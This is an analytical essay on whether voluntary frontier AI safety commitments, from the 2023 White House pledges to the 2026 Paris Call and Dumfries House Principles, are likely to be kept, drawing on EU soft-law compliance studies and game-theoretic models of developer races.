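# What the record of European soft law predicts about voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

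## What have AI developers promised, and what is European soft law?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since July 2023 they have signed a series of public promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, report what the models can do, let outsiders examine them and, in one case, abandon a model whose risks they cannot control. All of these promises are voluntary, and none of them imposes a fine on a signatory (a company or government that has publicly accepted the commitment) for breaking it.

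Three years of AI developers' conduct gives little basis for forecasting whether promises that nobody can enforce will change what they do. The European Union offers a longer record because it has relied for decades on soft law, which consists of rules or promises that aim to guide conduct without being legally binding. EU institutions have made many such requests of governments and companies, and researchers have counted how often the recipients complied. How useful those counts are for predicting what AI developers will do depends on how similar EU soft law is to the developers' promises, so the wording of both matters.

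### The White House commitments

The Biden administration secured the first major set of voluntary commitments from AI developers. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), the first comprehensive study of these commitments.

The companies made eight promises. They will "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find flaws, and will check in particular whether the models could help someone with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with hacking. They will share information about risks with one another and with governments. They will guard their model weights, the numbers that anyone could copy to obtain the trained model, and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four promises, which concern public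 trust, are to mark AI-generated sound and images, report what models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to GPT-4, Claude 2 or any other existing product. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, so it also applied to new models from companies some way behind the leaders.

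It is harder to tell what would count as a breach. For instance, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and advancing privacy. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests before they could score any company. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies, and only the promise on public reporting required them to publish anything. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

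### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), noted that some observers criticised the commitments for being voluntary, but thought it significant that Chinese and American companies had signed the same text.

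That text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats all eight White House promises in a single sentence as "current best practices". It also adds a procedure in which each company assesses the severe risks of its models and sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The company explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no mitigation can keep a risk below its threshold, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

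No other AI commitment is as demanding. A developer that honoured it might have to write off a model that was very expensive to train while its rivals carried on. But the company has considerable control over whether this happens. It chooses the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its own mitigations are good enough. It may also change its approach later, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons. Two requirements limit this control. Companies should give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

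In a separate statement in Seoul, Freshfields reported, 27 countries and the EU said they aimed to develop shared risk thresholds. They did not set any there, and the companies' pledge did not depend on the outcome of that work.

In the Seoul commitments, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can at least check whether each company has published one. Some signatories had done so before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework days before the summit. Those three had little left to do to meet the publication requirement, so their compliance is weak evidence that the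 Seoul commitments changed anything.

### The promises of late 2026

Three more documents appeared within ten weeks of one another. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of the main American AI companies, and six of them signed a short list of safety measures. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's article describes a four-point plan: companies will adopt controls to monitor what their models can do, give the staff who oversee them enough power, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board-level committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing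 it.

The accord now has deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with evaluators by 31 December, and the internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing these deadlines are unknown.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Macron hosted. The first list of signatories, in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), has six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), ten companies and four civil society groups. The declaration stayed open to others, and by the next day the list in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) had gained Japan, Sierra Leone and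 the United Kingdom and lost one company, Sakana AI. More importantly, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out.

In the Paris text, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also make a fairly concrete promise to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which a company could probably satisfy without changing what it does. On serious incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information and of exploring whether some mechanism for cooperation would help.

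In one sentence that sounds much firmer, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so the promise requires nothing in a country that has none. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The wording was still changing on the day. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, while the French original, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also lists verification.

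The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are softer still. King Charles convened AI companies in Scotland in September. The text grew out of confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation ran afterwards, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories to the ten principles, but The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes several of these companies only as having helped to develop them. It will be difficult to hold a company to a text when it is unclear whether the company signed it or only helped to write it.

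| Commitment | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul commitments (original signatories) | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
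| White House accord | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Paris Call (first list) | November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear under all four headings.

### What EU law means by "no binding force"

European soft law starts from Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties, which lets the EU institutions adopt five kinds of legal act. Regulations, directives and decisions are binding, while recommendations and opinions "have no binding force". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has nonetheless found that an institution uses a "power to exhort and persuade" when it adopts a recommendation. Andone and Coman-Kund base their account on that phrase in *Drafting EU Soft Law Instruments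 as Persuasive Governance Tools*, arguing that a recommendation works when its reasons convince the people who receive it.

"Soft law" is a scholars' term that does not appear in the treaties. It covers far more than the two non-binding acts in Article 288, and its instruments go by over 25 labels, including notices, communications and green papers. According to Láncos, in *Snapshot of the EU Soft Law Research Landscape*, the most widely accepted definition comes from the legal scholar Francis Snyder, who defines soft law as rules of conduct in instruments that have no legally binding force but may have indirect legal effects and are meant to have practical effects.

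The AI commitments fit that definition fairly well, though they came about differently. Much of EU soft law consists of requests from EU institutions to governments that may not have wanted them. An AI company that signs a commitment has agreed to the text and has often helped write it. That consent could make the company more likely to keep its promise, or it could just mean that companies sign only what suits them.

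Four forms of EU soft law bear on the comparison, and they differ most in whom they address.

An EU recommendation is a formal, non-binding act, usually addressed to national governments. The EU may use one to ask all of them to change their laws in the same direction, or to advise a single country. Every year, for example, it issues country-specific recommendations, which give each member state its own advice on economic and social policy.

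Guidelines have a more mixed audience. The treaty provides for guidelines on employment policy addressed to governments. The European Banking Authority writes guidelines for banks and for the national bodies that supervise them. In competition law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, issues notices to tell companies how it will treat certain cases. Láncos observes that some of these notices bind only the Commission, because companies may legitimately expect it to do as it announced.

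Under the open method of coordination, EU governments agree on common goals, report on their progress and review each other's results without the backing of binding law. The EU tends to use such methods in fields like education, where it lacks either the power or the political will to harmonise national laws.

Codes agreed with industry are addressed to companies. Sometimes an industry writes and enforces its own rules, as advertisers do through the European Advertising Standards Alliance, and sometimes public authorities set a framework and the industry writes the detailed rules. The AI commitments resemble these codes more than any other form of soft law. The EU also has a code of this kind for AI, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 (the GPAI Code), which companies can choose to use to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

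### Degrees of bindingness

Scholars disagree about whether a rule can be slightly binding. The Court of Justice treats an act as either binding or non-binding, and Andone and Coman-Kund would keep it that way because a category in between leaves people unsure what the law requires of them. Other scholars see a continuum. Fabien Terpan, whose work Láncos discusses, looks at a rule's source, content and enforcement, and calls it hard law only if both its content and its enforcement are hard. The two camps are partly answering different questions. Whether a judge must apply a rule may well be a yes-or-no matter, but how strongly the rule influences the people it addresses is a matter of degree, and predicting their conduct depends on that influence.

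In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), an article on international agreements, Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues proposed three dimensions for describing that degree. Obligation is the extent to which a rule binds those who accept it. Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority a third party, such as a court or inspectorate, has to interpret and apply the rule. A rule can score high on one dimension and low on another.

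A 1962 Commission recommendation, for example, asked member states to adopt a common European list of occupational diseases. It was highly precise, because a government could compare its own list with the European one line by line. Obligation was low but not zero, as a 1989 Court of Justice ruling shows. The case concerned Salvatore Grimaldi, a worker in Belgium whose hand condition the Belgian compensation fund refused to recognise as an occupational disease. The Court held that the recommendation gave him no enforceable rights, but that national courts must take recommendations into consideration when deciding disputes. Láncos describes this as a minimal duty, under which a judge may reject a recommendation after weighing it but may not simply ignore it. There was also some delegation, because independent judges could interpret the text, although they could not order Belgium to follow it.

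The Seoul promise to halt uses the strong verb "commit", and breaking it in public would be embarrassing, but no court has even Grimaldi's modest duty to consider it. The promise is precise about what the company must do, which is stop, but each company sets the condition that triggers it, so the same promise may be exact at one developer and nearly empty at another. There is almost no delegation, because the company makes the assessment itself and only has to explain how outside parties take part in it, "if at all".

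On paper, the old request about occupational diseases was the firmer of the two on all three dimensions. The White House accord of 2026 goes further than Seoul on delegation because it gives outside evaluators a role, but it gives nobody the authority to stop a model.

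## Why would anyone keep a promise that cannot be enforced?

Scholars of treaties, environmental agreements and EU soft law have debated this question for decades. *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law* (Zaelke and Higdon, 2021) sorts the answers into two approaches. In the "logic of consequences", people comply because of what they expect to gain or lose, and in the "logic of appropriateness", they comply because they think someone in their position ought to. The difference matters for a forecast because a company that behaves well only for fear of a new law will probably stop once the fear passes, while one that has come to believe in safety testing may continue.

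### The rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that the signatory already wanted to do what it promised. Delmas and Keller (2005), who studied voluntary environmental programmes that do not punish free-riders, start from the economist Mancur Olson's point that some firms will provide a public good, whatever other firms do, if they benefit enough themselves. An AI developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities, perhaps because its customers expect it, gives up nothing by promising to test them. This is shallow compliance, which means following a soft rule that matches what one already wanted to do. Deep compliance means following a soft rule that conflicts with one's existing priorities, as a developer would if it shelved a finished and profitable model to keep its promise.

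Concern for reputation is another possible reason to keep such a promise. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has shaped most work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In this game, each player gains by cheating in any single round, but all of them do better over time if nobody cheats. On this view, an institution helps by supplying information about who has complied, so that the others can retaliate or withdraw their trust. Officials do notice exposure. In *Soft law implementation in the EU multilevel system*, some officials whom Hartlapp interviewed in Germany compared explaining non-compliance with an EU guideline to "being in the pillory".

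Economists who study pollution have paid more attention to the threat that lawmakers will impose binding rules if voluntary action fails. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) presents a model in which a polluter joins an agreement because of this threat. In the model, the agreement achieves more when legislation is more likely.

Other scholars think the people involved can change their minds. Andone and Coman-Kund (2022), in *Persuasive rather than 'binding' EU soft law*, want the European Commission to "explain and convince" instead of presenting its advice as if it were law. Officials who spend years discussing and comparing their policies with those of other countries may also come to see a common standard as the right one.

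Finally, a signatory may want to keep its promise but be unable to. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent does not produce most of them itself, so it has to write and enforce rules for power stations and drivers, which takes expertise and money. An AI developer could similarly be unable to keep a promise to test for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

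These explanations can all be partly true. The political scientist Beth Simmons points out that scholars who stress shared norms hardly deny that coercion can help spread them.

### Good compliance or easy promises?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case for optimism. It openly assumes that states generally tend to keep their treaties. It argues that no statistic could settle whether this is true, because nobody knows how to count compliance against violations. For example, it is unclear whether Iraq's unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should offset its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

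They give three reasons for the assumption. Recalculating costs and benefits every time a rule applies takes a lot of work, so bureaucracies follow the rule by default, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade others. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and years of negotiation change what they think their interests are. Finally, states feel obliged to obey agreements they have signed.

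According to what political scientists call the managerial view, most breaches result from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take, rather than from a deliberate choice. The remedies are therefore clearer rules, technical help and more openness, with little role for punishment.

This explanation of why states keep treaties applies unevenly to AI. The sense of legal obligation is missing, because developers' promises are not law. Bureaucratic routine carries over better, because once a safety test is on a company's release checklist, someone has to argue for dropping it. Ambiguity is as much of a problem as it was with treaties. When the Reagan administration was developing missile defences, a legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against its own reading of a treaty that banned testing certain components. The unit applied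 its rules conscientiously and found that the tests complied, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. An AI developer that sets its own risk thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them is in much the same position.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the main reply to the managerial view. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance with treaties is generally high and that enforcement is rare, but argue that this does not show enforcement is unimportant, since states choose which treaties to sign. They illustrate this with a school official who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds as few as in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched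 to easier music.

Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how much it changes states' behaviour compared with having no treaty. Deeper treaties bring larger gains, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. An agreement to cut them by 5 per cent holds if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

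Several famous agreements are shallow by this measure. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The SALT II arms treaty let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention a similar case, in which members of the international whaling convention fully respected their quotas but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

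Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international body limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. It then required tankers to carry special ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, which fits the managerial emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The case does not show whether easy inspection or the threat of detention did more to raise compliance.

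Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument about compliance rates, because a high rate means little until one knows how much the promise required. Their argument that deep promises always need enforcement is weaker. They admit that the arms cuts at the end of the Cold War were deep and had little enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system made those cuts easier than they look. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

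### A condition for keeping a promise

The explanations based on consequences fit into one inequality. It is an illustration, and the figures below are invented. A firm keeps a promise when

*C* < *B* + *d* × *R* + Δ*p* × *L*

Here *C* is the cost of keeping the promise, and *B* is the private benefit of keeping it, such as fewer accidents. *d* is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, and *R* is the reputational loss if they do. Δ*p* is how much the firm's own breach would raise the chance of legislation, and *L* is what that legislation would cost the firm.

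| | Publish a safety framework | Shelve a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the promise | $2 million | $2,000 million |
| Private benefit | $1 million | $200 million |
| Detection × reputational loss | 95% × $3 million = $2.85 million | 30% × $1,000 million = $300 million |
| Rise in chance of legislation × its cost | 0.1 points × $5,000 million = $5 million | 10 points × $5,000 million = $500 million |
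| Total on the right-hand side | $8.85 million | $1,000 million |
| Result | The firm keeps the promise | The firm breaks it |

The firm publishes its framework even if nobody is threatening to legislate. It releases the dangerous model even though a breach would cost it far more in reputation and legal risk than failing to publish the framework would. Certain detection alone would not change this, because it would raise the cost of a breach to $1,700 million, still less than the cost of shelving the model. If the chance of legislation also rose by 20 percentage points, the cost of a breach would reach $2,200 million and the firm would keep its promise.

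Delay could weaken the costly promise further, because legislation takes time and a firm in a hurry cares less about costs that lie years away. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models this delay. In the model, a polluter keeps a non-binding agreement only if doing so costs no more than the discounted cost of the later law, including what the polluter would spend on lobbying against it. A polluter that discounts the future heavily may sign without meaning to comply, just to postpone the law. In the example, a firm that discounts future costs by half would count the $500 million as $250 million.

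The private benefit may also be too small from society's point of view. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition among AI developers and assumes that a catastrophe would hurt all of them, so each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. How much a developer loses by holding back also depends on what its rivals do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its safety standards, the market pushes the others to follow.

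A firm can also avoid openly breaking a promise by revising it, as the Seoul commitments allow. A well-explained revision will probably damage the firm's reputation less than a broken promise would.

The inequality leaves out persuasion and capacity. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is wrong may not make the calculation at all, and a firm that does not know how to keep its promise will fail whatever the incentives.

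### Why a threat against everyone restrains each firm less

Legislation usually applies to a whole industry, so the last term of the inequality shrinks as more firms sign. Suppose lawmakers judge the industry by its overall record, and the chance of legislation rises by 40 percentage points if every signatory breaks the promise to shelve dangerous models. A sole signatory's breach accounts for all 40 points, an expected cost to the firm of $2,000 million. This brings the right-hand side to $2,500 million, and the firm keeps its promise. With four signatories, each breach adds 10 points, as in the table. With 16, the number that first signed at Seoul, each adds only 2.5 points, or $125 million. Each breach also costs every one of the other 15 companies $125 million, but the firm that commits it does not bear those losses.

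*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows that the threat can instead remain strong if the regulator sets one target for the whole industry and is certain to act when the industry misses it. In the paper's simplest example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution, and the regulator will tax both unless total emissions fall from 20 units to 16. Under the tax, each firm would make a profit of $64. If they share the reduction, each makes $96. If only one firm cuts its emissions, it makes $84 and the free-rider makes $100.

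Each firm would like the other to make the cut. But a firm that expects no help still prefers $84 to $64, so it makes the whole cut alone and the industry meets its target. Its own decision determines whether the tax is imposed, so the threat is as strong as if it were the only firm. With many firms, some take part and the rest free-ride.

Tougher targets make this less reliable. If the regulator wants emissions cut to 12 units, a firm that makes all the cuts itself earns $36, the same as under the tax, so neither firm acting is also a stable outcome.

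European carmakers once accepted a collective target of this general kind. The AI commitments, by contrast, set no industry-wide figure and name no law that would follow automatically from failure, so a developer can reasonably think that its own breach will make little difference to whether lawmakers act. A breach by a leading developer might be an exception if it were serious enough to shock lawmakers by itself.

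### A model of an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to examine whether commitments can work when developers are racing one another. In its main example, 100 development teams compete in pairs, in races of 100 rounds on average. Each team develops either safely, at a cost of 1 unit a round and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a speed of 1.5. In every round the two teams split 4 units of income in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, or the two teams share it if they tie. A team that ignores safety risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

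If the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, their formula gives two safe teams an average of 51 units a round each, and two unsafe teams only about 31. But when an unsafe team races a safe one, the unsafe team averages about 61 and the safe team 0.6. Each team is therefore tempted to cut corners, although both would be better off if neither did. With these figures, the dilemma exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, both teams earn more by taking the risk. Above it, teams tend to choose safety without outside pressure.

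Han and colleagues then let the teams make commitments. Before a race, each team may offer to develop safely, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A team may also refuse and take risks openly without being punished. If a team commits and then develops unsafely, its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down, though a partner that does this also slows itself. Over time, teams copy the strategies of more successful teams and occasionally try another at random.

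In the lower part of the dilemma range, the strategy that becomes most common is to commit, develop safely with a partner that also commits, punish a partner that cheats, and develop unsafely against anyone who refuses to commit. Refusing brings no advantage against these teams because they speed up too. When the risk is low, most teams refuse to commit and take risks openly, which is the better outcome in this model. A blanket penalty on all unsafe development would have discouraged that risk-taking. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams that commit and then break their word survive in the population.

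These commitments are voluntary only in that teams choose whether to make them. Once made, they carry a penalty, and the paper suggests using legal contracts to ensure compliance. The result therefore supports letting companies choose whether to sign a promise with sanctions attached. It gives little support to the Seoul commitments, which have no sanctions.

Some of the assumptions are also generous. Teams race in pairs, follow one fixed strategy throughout, and can see when a partner has cheated. A disaster destroys only the gains of the team that took the risk, so the model excludes harm to the public, and "better" at low risk means better for the developers. People do not seem to follow fixed strategies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player's choices depended on what the opponent did and who was ahead, though this came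 from exploratory analysis and the experiment did not test commitments.

Firms may be able to hold back without the threat of a formal penalty if a disaster would ruin everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time. Both race when the risk of disaster is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can hold back. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, and a public promise might help each firm know which one the other expects. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival reacts.

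Gan is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh. In his model, if one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. Much of the difference arises because Gan's developers each choose a fixed share of computing power for research, while Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to a rival's moves.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right | What would count against it |
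|---|---|---|
| The promise matches existing plans | High compliance with cheap promises, low with costly ones, and little change in conduct after signing | Signatories change course at real cost to themselves |
| A breach costs reputation | Better compliance where outsiders can easily check and compare signatories | Publicity about breaches leaves conduct unchanged |
| Failure brings legislation | Compliance rises as a law comes closer and falls when the threat recedes | Compliance stays the same whatever lawmakers do |
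| Discussion changes minds | Slow improvement over years of contact, which lasts after outside pressure ends | Long participation makes no difference |
| Signatories lack capacity | Failures mostly among poorer or smaller signatories and on difficult tasks | Rich and skilled signatories fail at easy tasks that they find inconvenient |

Some evidence fits almost any row. A developer that publishes a safety framework on time may have planned to publish it anyway, feared embarrassment, hoped to prevent a law or believed in the idea. We learn more from promises that are hard to keep, especially when the signatory has plenty of money and expertise, because neither convenience nor lack of capacity can then explain the result. If signatories keep complying after a threat of legislation has gone away, fear of the law was probably not their main reason.

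## How often do governments act on EU recommendations?

EU governments usually act on the recommendations they receive, but they seldom carry them out in full. The European Commission's *2026 European Semester* (2026), its latest yearly review, reports at least "some progress" on half of the recommendations from 2025. Governments had fully carried out only 3 per cent of them.

Such figures do not show how much governments did because the EU asked. A government that tackles youth unemployment after the EU recommends it may have promised voters the same thing, or a recession may have forced it to act. Much of the information also comes from interested parties. Governments describe their own actions to the Commission and have a reason to make them sound impressive, and the Commission grades progress under a process it runs itself.

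Inaction is no easier to interpret. Germany overhauled its public employment services in 2002 and 2004, so it had little left to do on that subject afterwards. In a count of new measures from 2005 onwards, a country that has already made the reforms looks the same as one that ignores the advice.

### The employment strategy, 2005 to 2009

That count comes from *The (In)Effectiveness of the European Employment Strategy* (Copeland and ter Haar, 2011). The strategy began in 1997 and became the model for the open method of coordination. It combines common guidelines with national reports, peer review and, in some years, recommendations to individual countries.

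Copeland and ter Haar read the annual reports of ten countries from 2005 to 2009 and recorded every response to seven guidelines, on subjects such as youth unemployment, undeclared work and adult training. For each response, they noted what kind of instrument the government used and how much it changed existing policy. Because they assumed that governments exaggerated, they counted a measure only in the year it began and treated future plans as preparation at most. But they could not see anything a government left out of its report.

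Copeland and ter Haar found 1,051 responses. In 165 of these (16 per cent), the government acknowledged that a goal was important but did nothing further, which they call lip service. Another 370 (35 per cent) were preparatory steps, such as discussion papers, task forces and bills that parliament had yet to pass. The other 516 (49 per cent) were policy instruments. They included 264 laws, 156 pieces of national soft law such as codes of conduct, and 17 agreements between employers and unions. The reports described the remaining 79 too vaguely to classify. Of the 516 instruments, 309 created, replaced or abolished a policy, while the rest adjusted an existing one, for example by changing the level of a benefit.

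A quarter of all responses to a strategy with no legal force were binding national laws. This is a respectable result for soft law, but most of the compliance looks shallow. France, which adopted the most instruments (99), called the integration of young people "an on-going preoccupation" in its 2007 report. Latvia had a serious problem with undeclared work and adopted almost a third of all the measures under the guideline that covered it. Most of Britain's 13 measures on education and skills date from 2009, and Copeland and ter Haar attribute them to the economic downturn.

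### Did governments go beyond their own plans?

Deep compliance is more useful for predicting whether an AI developer would shelve a profitable model. Copeland and ter Haar looked for it in the recommendations that the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, sent to each country from 2007. The recommendations covered areas where the country was weak, so in principle they should have pushed governments to do things they had not planned.

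The ten countries received 126 recommendations, including some milder requests to focus on a subject. Many repeated the previous year's advice, so they covered only 61 policy areas, counting each country's areas separately. Copeland and ter Haar treated a country as compliant in an area if it adopted at least one policy instrument there. Governments complied in 35 of the 61 areas, or 57 per cent. The rate ranged from 16 per cent in Germany to 100 per cent in the United Kingdom.

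| Country | Areas with a recommendation | Areas where the government acted |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Sweden | 5 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 3 |
| Slovenia | 7 | 5 |
| France | 6 | 4 |
| Poland | 6 | 4 |
| Italy | 7 | 4 |
| Latvia | 8 | 4 |
| Czech Republic | 9 | 3 |
| Germany | 6 | 1 |

The test is lenient, because a single new instrument in the right area was enough to pass, even if it did only part of what the Council had recommended. Some governments still failed repeatedly. The Czech government received advice in 2007, 2008 and 2009 to encourage investment in training for older and low-skilled workers, and did not act in any of those years.

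It is also unclear whether 57 per cent is more than governments would have achieved without recommendations. The country figures in the paper allow a rough check. The seven guidelines cover 25 detailed subjects, which makes 250 combinations of country and subject. Between 2005 and 2009, governments adopted at least one instrument in 156 of these (62 per cent), with or without a recommendation. The comparison is not a fair one, because the recommendations covered only three of the five years and were aimed at subjects where a country was behind, but it provides no evidence that a recommendation made action much more likely.

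### Governments negotiated their own recommendations

Even the 57 per cent figure overstates how well the method works, because governments helped to decide what the EU would ask of them. In late 2010, Copeland and ter Haar interviewed four anonymous EU officials about how the process worked.

Officials in the Commission's employment department wrote the first draft after reading a country's report. Their colleagues then standardised the wording, took care not to describe how serious a problem was, and evened out the number of recommendations between countries to avoid political trouble. Each government could then hold unlimited private meetings with the Commission to negotiate the number and exact wording of its recommendations. Governments lobbied for a short, simple list that suited their existing policies. Finally, the governments approved all the countries' recommendations as a single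 document, normally by consensus, which gave each an informal veto. One official said the final set was "always very different" from the first draft.

A government that did not intend to act on a recommendation could thus try to have it removed before anyone measured compliance. Copeland and ter Haar conclude that the recommendations were little more than an extension of shallow compliance. That may go slightly too far, since it rests on four interviews and the Czech government evidently did not have advice removed that it then ignored for three years. But the negotiations make the failures more significant, since governments had agreed to the wording and still took no substantive action in 26 of the 61 areas.

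AI developers set their own risk thresholds, so a high compliance rate on their part would need the same discount.

### Grading the European Semester

Since 2011, country-specific recommendations have been part of the European Semester, the EU's yearly cycle for reviewing national economic and social policies. They now cover taxes, pensions, banks and courts as well as employment. The Commission proposes them, the Council may amend them before adopting them, and the Commission later grades each country's progress.

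Wolff and Efstathiou (2019), in *What Drives Implementation of the European Union's Policy Recommendations*, converted those grades into numbers:

| Commission's grade | Score |
|---|---|
| No progress | 0 |
| Limited progress | 25 |
| Some progress | 50 |
| Substantial progress | 75 |
| Full implementation | 100 |

The lower grades require little action. In its 2026 review, the European Commission gave "limited progress" for measures that a government had credibly announced in a national plan but not yet adopted, so a country could score 25 before changing anything.

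Wolff and Efstathiou split each recommendation into its parts. In 2017, for example, the EU recommended that France reduce the regulatory burden on firms, open up services to competition and simplify public support for innovation. That single recommendation counts as three parts. Their data contain 1,901 parts from 2013 to 2018 and leave out budget targets, which the Commission assesses separately. On average, countries made between "limited" and "some" progress. Scores fell after 2014, particularly sharply in 2018.

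Some subjects did much better than others:

| Policy area | Average score |
|---|---|
| Financial services | 53 |
| Access to finance | 45 |
| Skills and lifelong learning | 42 |
| Childcare | 41 |
| Unemployment benefits | 29 |
| Pensions and long-term public finances | 29 |
| Competition in services | 26 |
| Broadening the tax base | 22 |

Governments were fairly willing to repair their banks after a financial crisis and to provide childcare. They were much less willing to remove tax breaks, reform pensions or expose protected professions to competition, all of which impose losses on people likely to object. Wolff and Efstathiou think differences in urgency, political cost and the time a reform takes can explain the pattern.

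Lack of capacity explains less of it. Luxembourg had the lowest average score (23), while the United Kingdom again had the highest (51). Germany (30) and Sweden (31) were also among the bottom five, although none of these three low scorers is short of money or trained officials. Better-governed countries did score higher once the researchers allowed for other factors, so capacity probably matters somewhat.

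Scores could have fallen even if governments were not losing interest. Darvas (2024), in *Countries are still slow to follow European Union policy recommendations*, mentions the explanation that governments carry out the easy reforms first. Those then disappear from the list, while the EU repeats many of the difficult ones, so the average recommendation gets harder each year.

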